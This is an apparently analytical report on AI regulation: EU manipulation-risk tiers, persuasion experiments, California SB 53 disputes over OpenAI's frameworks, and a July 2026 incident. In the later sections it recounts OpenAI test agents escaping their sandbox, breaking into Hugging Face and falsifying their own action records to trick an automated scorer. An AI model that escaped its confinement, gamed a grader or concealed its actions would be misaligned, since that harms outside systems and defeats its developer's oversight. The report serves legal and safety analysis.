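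A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives. A company such as Meta, which declined to sign, has not promised to define tiers for manipulation. But if it left the risk out entirely, it would have to explain why manipulation was not a systemic risk for its models, or how it had dealt with the risk another way.

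### How four companies treat manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, also covered cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model would reach the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

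Before publishing its *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's articles and conversations changed people's political opinions more than material by human writers did. The model's text was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model a medium persuasion risk.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the change on April 15, 2025. OpenAI would handle persuasion through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The announcement also introduced the five criteria for tracking a risk but did not explain which ones persuasion failed to meet.

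The requirement that persuasion is most likely to have failed is that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Influence campaigns usually take weeks or months, which gives a company time to close the accounts behind them. An election is a difficult case, however, because it is hard to rerun if the deception comes to light afterward. It is harder to argue that persuasion failed the measurability requirement, since OpenAI had been measuring it.

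Manipulation returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, which are cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. For manipulation, it says it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach, which it calls exploratory. The sections on the other three risks each contain a table of tiers. The manipulation section refers to "this risk tier" but does not describe one.

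This appears to omit two things the Code requires of signatories: estimates of the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and measurable tiers for all four named risks. OpenAI could point out that the published document is only a summary of the framework that signatories give the AI Office in unredacted form, so the full version may contain more. It could also point out that the Code welcomes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, but it would have to demonstrate that its methods do so.

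OpenAI also defines the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The definition leaves out the Code's references to high-stakes decision-makers, personalized targeting and long conversations.

Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Two months later, the company reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the threshold. The threshold is qualitative, and "substantially" leaves much to judgment, but Google DeepMind has committed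 to checking for this ability before release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote for the risks it ranks highest, has no threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic covers that risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law.

xAI signed the safety chapter too. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 dealt with malicious use and loss of control, and had no separate category for manipulation. The nearest measure was a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This measures a tendency to lie, which is relevant to deception, but a model could pass while being extremely persuasive. It could also fail without persuading anybody.

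### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have tested AI persuasion in several large experiments since 2025. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned 900 people in the United States to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than the human opponent in 64 percent of the comparisons where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without it, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people.

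A much larger study suggests that personal information matters less than this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models and measured their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale. Personalization had a small effect, while additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 percent and instructions on how to argue by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26.

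The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate, and with the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. This result is the most relevant to the Code. Persuading people with true and relevant arguments is a normal part of politics, but a model that persuades them with a large number of claims, some of them false, comes much closer to manipulation, even if nobody instructed it to lie.

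Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, they assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around 10 points. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements.

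Critics doubt that such results would carry over to a real campaign, where voters can ignore a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues examined this problem in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either one. After including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. However, traditional methods were much easier to scale.

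Simon and Altay argue more broadly in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that better or cheaper content need not have much effect on an election. Political messages compete for limited attention, and most voters already have loyalties and trusted sources that are hard to shift.

These objections are stronger against predictions that AI will soon decide elections than against the need to assess the risk. Paid participants who agree to a conversation are an unusual audience, but millions of people now choose to talk with AI models every day, and a company that wanted to influence its own users would not have to pay them to listen. Chen and colleagues also expect the balance to change if it becomes easier to get voters to use persuasive chatbots.

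### Monitoring after release or testing before it

OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. The argument has some merit for influence operations, because their success depends on fake accounts, audiences and timing, none of which exist in a laboratory. Monitoring can also show how a campaign fares in the real world. For example, OpenAI reported in May 2024 that five covert operations had used its models and that none had gained a meaningful audience by doing so.

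The experiments also support part of the argument. Salvi and colleagues found a clear benefit from personal information, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one. A developer who relies on a single test could therefore misjudge how a model will perform with other people and instructions.

But the same experiments show that researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness before anyone uses it in a campaign. They can give a new model and an older one the instructions of a skilled propagandist, then check whether the new model is much better at changing minds. That is the kind of information a tier requires, though it would not predict the outcome of an election. Tests with human participants are slow and expensive, but under the Code, at least 20 business days is already considered an appropriate period for most evaluations.

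Monitoring also has weaknesses. A developer can see what its users ask for, but often not where they post the results or whether anyone believes them. It may discover a campaign to influence an election only after the vote. It cannot monitor copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a small, freely available model for persuasion could make it about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

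Monitoring looks more effective under OpenAI's narrower definition than it would under the Code's, because coordinated campaigns leave traces across many accounts that investigators can connect. A model that misleads one official over a series of private conversations may leave no such traces.

The Code treats the two methods as complements, requiring model evaluations during the full assessment before release and monitoring afterward. The AI Office took the same position at its July meeting with signatories, where, according to CADE, it said data on real use can complement earlier testing. OpenAI has given good reasons to monitor for manipulation, but they do not justify leaving manipulation without an estimate or a tier.

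### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the AI Office's first formal requests for information, made in late August. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not mention manipulation. Some developers of the most advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

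A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing.

Since October, the most visible enforcement work has been the Commission's inquiry into the AI agents that hacked outside organizations. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could matter to any company that relies on monitoring instead of tests, although a model that conceals its own behavior is a different problem from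 a user who conceals a propaganda campaign.

In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission interprets the Code's requirement that signatories assign responsibility within the company for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The report includes a checklist for assigning these responsibilities.

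In an open letter, The Future Society, two other organizations and several researchers and members of the European Parliament have asked EU leaders for stronger enforcement. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. For manipulation, the AI Office could start by checking which of the unredacted frameworks it must receive from signatories contain a measurable tier.

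## GPT-5.3-Codex and the duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that violates its framework breaks California law even if nobody is harmed. The first public accusation of such a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

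In the text that AGORA reproduces, a framework must cover ten topics. Three of them concern how a company gets from a test to a decision: how it sets and assesses its thresholds, what mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The others include the response to critical safety incidents, the use of standards and best practices, and internal governance.

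The law sets no minimum for any of these topics. A framework that never mentioned outside assessors would be incomplete, but a promise to use them where appropriate might well be enough.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It can publish these in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a model. Outsiders can then compare the card with the framework. They learn much less about internal use, because developers send summaries of their risk assessments for that use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

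SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about following its framework. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not extend to the duty to follow the framework itself. Suppose a company promises to run a test before every release, and a manager reasonably but wrongly believes that the engineers have run it. If the company then publishes that the test was run, it may have a defense for the statement, but it has still broken its promise to run the test.

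The 30-day rule for publishing and justifying changes to a framework does not expressly require a company to publish a change before it takes effect. A company might therefore try to drop a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it. The text does not settle which reading is correct.

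Only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that omits three promised safeguards from one release has committed one violation or three. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

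### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, the company was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of them, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

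OpenAI released the model with safeguards against misuse by customers, including automated monitoring and identity checks for people who often used its riskier functions. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which protect against harmful actions the model takes on its own. A model that is good at hacking could disable the company's monitoring, sabotage its research or copy itself elsewhere. It could do so during internal use, before any customer has access.

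The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the High rating had triggered a requirement for misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had already addressed the point in the system card, writing that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require safeguards for internal deployment. It wrote that it had meant to require them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the finding.

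OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it met the requirement anyway. For five months it had monitored internal use of its Codex models, but only after the fact. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It introduced these reports in 2025 to describe its safeguards and verify that they work, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The allegation therefore depends mainly on whether the requirement applied.

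### Which framework was binding in February

OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. That framework could not have been binding when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because the company published it almost four months later.

SB 53 defines a framework by its function, so the binding document was most likely version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published and used to assess the model's most severe risks. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's interpretation of the framework but did not argue that the document lacked legal force.

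That argument would have helped OpenAI little. If the Preparedness Framework was not its framework under SB 53, OpenAI would have violated the more basic duty to publish one, unless it had published another that qualified. Anthropic had avoided this uncertainty by naming its Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 framework before the law took effect.

OpenAI could argue more narrowly that only some parts of the Preparedness Framework were binding. In its May announcement, OpenAI described the document as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". But the misalignment safeguards are a poor example of such a practice. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include models that evade their developer's control, and it requires a framework to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight.

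### How a court might read an ambiguous promise

SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting a company's framework, but it directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Since one purpose is to inform the public, a court might ask how a well-informed outsider would have understood the promise, rather than what OpenAI intended. California contract law offers an analogy. When other rules leave a term uncertain, courts interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty, which here would be OpenAI, the framework's only author.

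OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract, and that a company should not face penalties under an unclear rule. The fair-notice objection is weaker than usual here because OpenAI wrote the rule. But OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, and could not have known that it would become legally binding.

Outside readers disagree on how clear the wording was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, summarized the requirement much as the Midas Project later did, saying that High cybersecurity capability calls for misalignment safeguards in large-scale internal deployment, but it added the word "probably". This suggests that the Midas Project's reading was the more natural one, but that a careful reader could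 still doubt it.

On balance, the Midas Project has the better argument about what the promise meant. OpenAI's good faith would protect it against a claim that it made misleading statements, but not against one that it failed to follow its framework. The promise's ambiguity might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

OpenAI could also have clarified the framework before releasing the model, as the Midas Project pointed out. Instead, it explained the intended meaning in the model's system card and left the change in wording to future versions of the framework. The 30-day rule applied only if the note narrowed the old promise rather than clarifying it. In that case, OpenAI had until early March to publish a modified framework and a justification.

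### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The system card contains evidence on both sides.

OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

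In tests by the security company Irregular, however, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks, which required planning and recovery from errors. In some of Irregular's other tests, the model gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behavior but also found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models.

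OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It applied the High safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but for autonomy it treated the lack of positive evidence as enough reason to leave out the misalignment safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed those safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

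Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack shows that serious damage can begin inside a company's own testing systems, where misalignment safeguards are supposed to work. Experimental models carried out the attack, so it is not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made further allegations, claiming that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Frontier Governance Framework was in force by then, so it was clear which document was binding.

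According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning it a risk tier in each. The system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. OpenAI had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, rating Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and described the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices align with the law.

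This answer is reasonable for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, where the levels in the two documents are nearly the same. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out roughly what its tier is. The answer does not work for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category, or for harmful manipulation, which it no longer tracks.

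OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. In that case it may have followed its framework but would still need to explain why it left the results out of the summaries that SB 53 requires at release. This allegation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on the meaning of a disputed phrase.

### What the attorney general has done

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The steps Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced since then concern the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta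 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so whether the company kept its promises may matter even in a case under older laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

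The remedies may help explain the choice of laws. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty but does not mention court orders to change a company's practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking such orders, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would cost as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of a case under that law.

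As of early December 2026, no court had decided what OpenAI's promise about misalignment safeguards meant, so other developers had no ruling to guide them.

### Why a company might promise less

Suppose one company promises 200 hours of outside testing before each release and completes 190, while another promises "appropriate" testing and completes 20 hours. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty, but the second probably has not, although its model received about a tenth as much testing.

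Precise promises therefore carry a legal risk that a company can avoid by making vague promises or none. A company cannot breach its framework by failing to prevent a harm that the framework omits. SB 53 limits such omissions for catastrophic risks by requiring frameworks to describe thresholds and mitigations for them, but a company can leave out smaller harms and other kinds of harm. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law lets a company pick its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company not violate the plan or lie about it.

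Companies will have a reason to write unclear promises if courts accept their explanations of what those promises mean. If courts instead interpret unclear promises against them, companies will have a reason to write precisely, but also to delete anything they are not sure they can do.

Some pressures encourage companies to keep their frameworks strong and follow them. A company that weakens its framework has to justify the change in public, where customers, employees and journalists can criticize it. SB 53 also protects safety employees who report violations of the law to the attorney general. The EU Code of Practice requires measurable tiers, which limits how vague its signatories can be. Because the maximum penalty is so small, these pressures may influence companies more than the prospect of a fine does.

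### Disclosure without a duty to mitigate

A company could comply with SB 53 and still release a model it knows is dangerous. If its framework allowed it, the company could assess a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of the result and release the model. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But the findings express an intention, and the penalties section does not list a lack of due care as a violation.

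Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law on these grounds, concluding that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". By contrast, the vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits that description, since a nonprofit made the accusation and press coverage made it widely known.

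*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, defends California's approach. According to the report, legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management while the state collects evidence for better rules later. The contributors regard the law as a first step and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, although that does not affect whether its argument is sound.

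OpenAI's testing supports the case for flexibility. The company revised its cybersecurity tests repeatedly between April 2025 and February 2026, adding harder scenarios and removing tasks that had become trivial. A statute that required the April 2025 tests would have been out of date before SB 53 took effect.

But this argument is much stronger against writing particular tests and thresholds into law than against a general duty to take reasonable measures against a known catastrophic risk, because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

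### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, which goes further on verification than California's law does and restores one element of the vetoed SB 1047.

An audit could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project relied on public documents, so it could say only that OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked which safeguards existed and how OpenAI's experts had reached their judgment about autonomy. The auditor would also have had to decide what the disputed sentence required, which might have exposed the ambiguity before the dispute arose.

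However, a yearly audit could come after several models had already reached the public, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between June and September 2026. The audit might still lead the company to correct its practices before the next release, and California's attorney general could use the findings.

Audits also would not remove the incentive to promise less, and might even strengthen it by making a company more likely to face consequences for breaking a promise. An auditor who measures a company against its own framework has no basis for objecting to the absence of a safeguard the company never promised.

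## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one was injured. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. California's emergency office nevertheless concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

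### What happened and who noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of its product safeguards because refusals would hide how much damage a model could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part by repeating one step of the attack and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

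The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, studied the event at OpenAI's request and identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and 700 that joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring system worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to pass.

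The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. They also used four accounts on four other online services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, contained it, and on July 16 announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside the company. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the agents broke in, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

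In late May, before the intrusion, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and testing resumed. The company has since conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

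### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the office must also accept reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one too. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the analysis is the same under all three laws.

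Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but without an injury this provision would not apply even if they could have reached weights there. The injury condition is strange for theft, because if a criminal group copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the provision would not require a report until somebody was hurt.

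Under SB 53, loss of control over a frontier model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define "loss of control", but agents that ignore their restrictions and attack another company for days without the developer's knowledge are about as clear an example as one could expect. This provision describes the event best, but does not cover it because the event caused no death or bodily injury.

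SB 53 also requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The intrusion was a type of conduct the law lists, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but its harm fell far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. It killed or injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

The remaining kind of reportable incident is deception, the only kind that requires no actual harm. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the model does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

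When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood findings of August 26 greatly strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive. Agents had tampered with records of their own actions so that the scoring system would not flag them as cheating. A tool that checks whether a model solved a task honestly looks like a form of monitoring, although OpenAI could reply that the scoring system grades a test and is not one of its "controls or monitoring".

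The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so Arnold and Llerena have the better reading.

The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential harm, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury. OpenAI calls the event a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed, which sounds like an increase in risk. But the statute requires the deception to have taken place in a manner that demonstrates the risk, and it was the hacking that alarmed people. Falsified test records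 are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than a successful attack on an outside company.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR and Redwood published their findings about the altered records 16 days later. Given those findings, the event is close enough to the deception provision that a cautious developer would have filed a report, although the office could still reasonably conclude that the hack did not meet the threshold.

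The public might have learned nothing even from a mandatory report, because critical safety incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also asks developers to submit them confidentially. OpenAI's voluntary account was far more detailed than a report must be: the required contents are the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

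### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

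The first outcome clearly did not occur. Hugging Face is very important to AI developers, but it contained the attack, so any disruption was hardly irreversible. An infringement of fundamental rights is more plausible. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents obtained some private data. If that included personal data, they at least arguably infringed this right. Harm to property could also qualify, depending on what the cleanup cost and how much harm counts as "serious".

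The Commission has given developers little help in interpreting that word. Its draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and explicitly excludes reports about general-purpose models.

The EU Code of Practice is more specific. It sets different deadlines for different outcomes and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category the Act's definition does not mention. An intrusion into several of a company's production systems easily fits that description. OpenAI signed the Code, so it had promised to report such breaches even if it doubted that the Act required it.

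### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | In force in July 2026? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Yes | AGORA |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Yes | AGORA |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, starts January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
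| SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
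| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes | Future of Life Institute |

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it sets no number of days. The Code's deadlines apply to a first report. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission could not enforce any of this in July because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

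The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered its involvement on July 20, its report was due by July 25 under the Code and would have been due by August 4 under SB 53, had that law applied. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 23, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. None of these rules would have produced a warning during the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it at the time.

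### Does the EU duty cover internal testing?

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The research model was unreleased, and the evaluation was internal.

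Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The difference between the two models supports Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released and was available in Europe, and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. The exemption applies only to testing before release, so it could not exempt OpenAI from that duty once Sol was on sale. Sol played a small part in the attack, but the Act covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly".

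The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one. The argument that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet is therefore less convincing.

The EU duty therefore probably covered the event through GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that the model was already on the market when its agents acted and that the harm was serious enough. If the research model had acted alone, the duty would probably not have applied, even to an equally damaging attack. No court has ruled on this, but the AI Office is acting as though it has authority here. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the office sent its requests for information after judging that the documents the companies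 had volunteered were not enough.

### What OpenAI reported and how it classed the event

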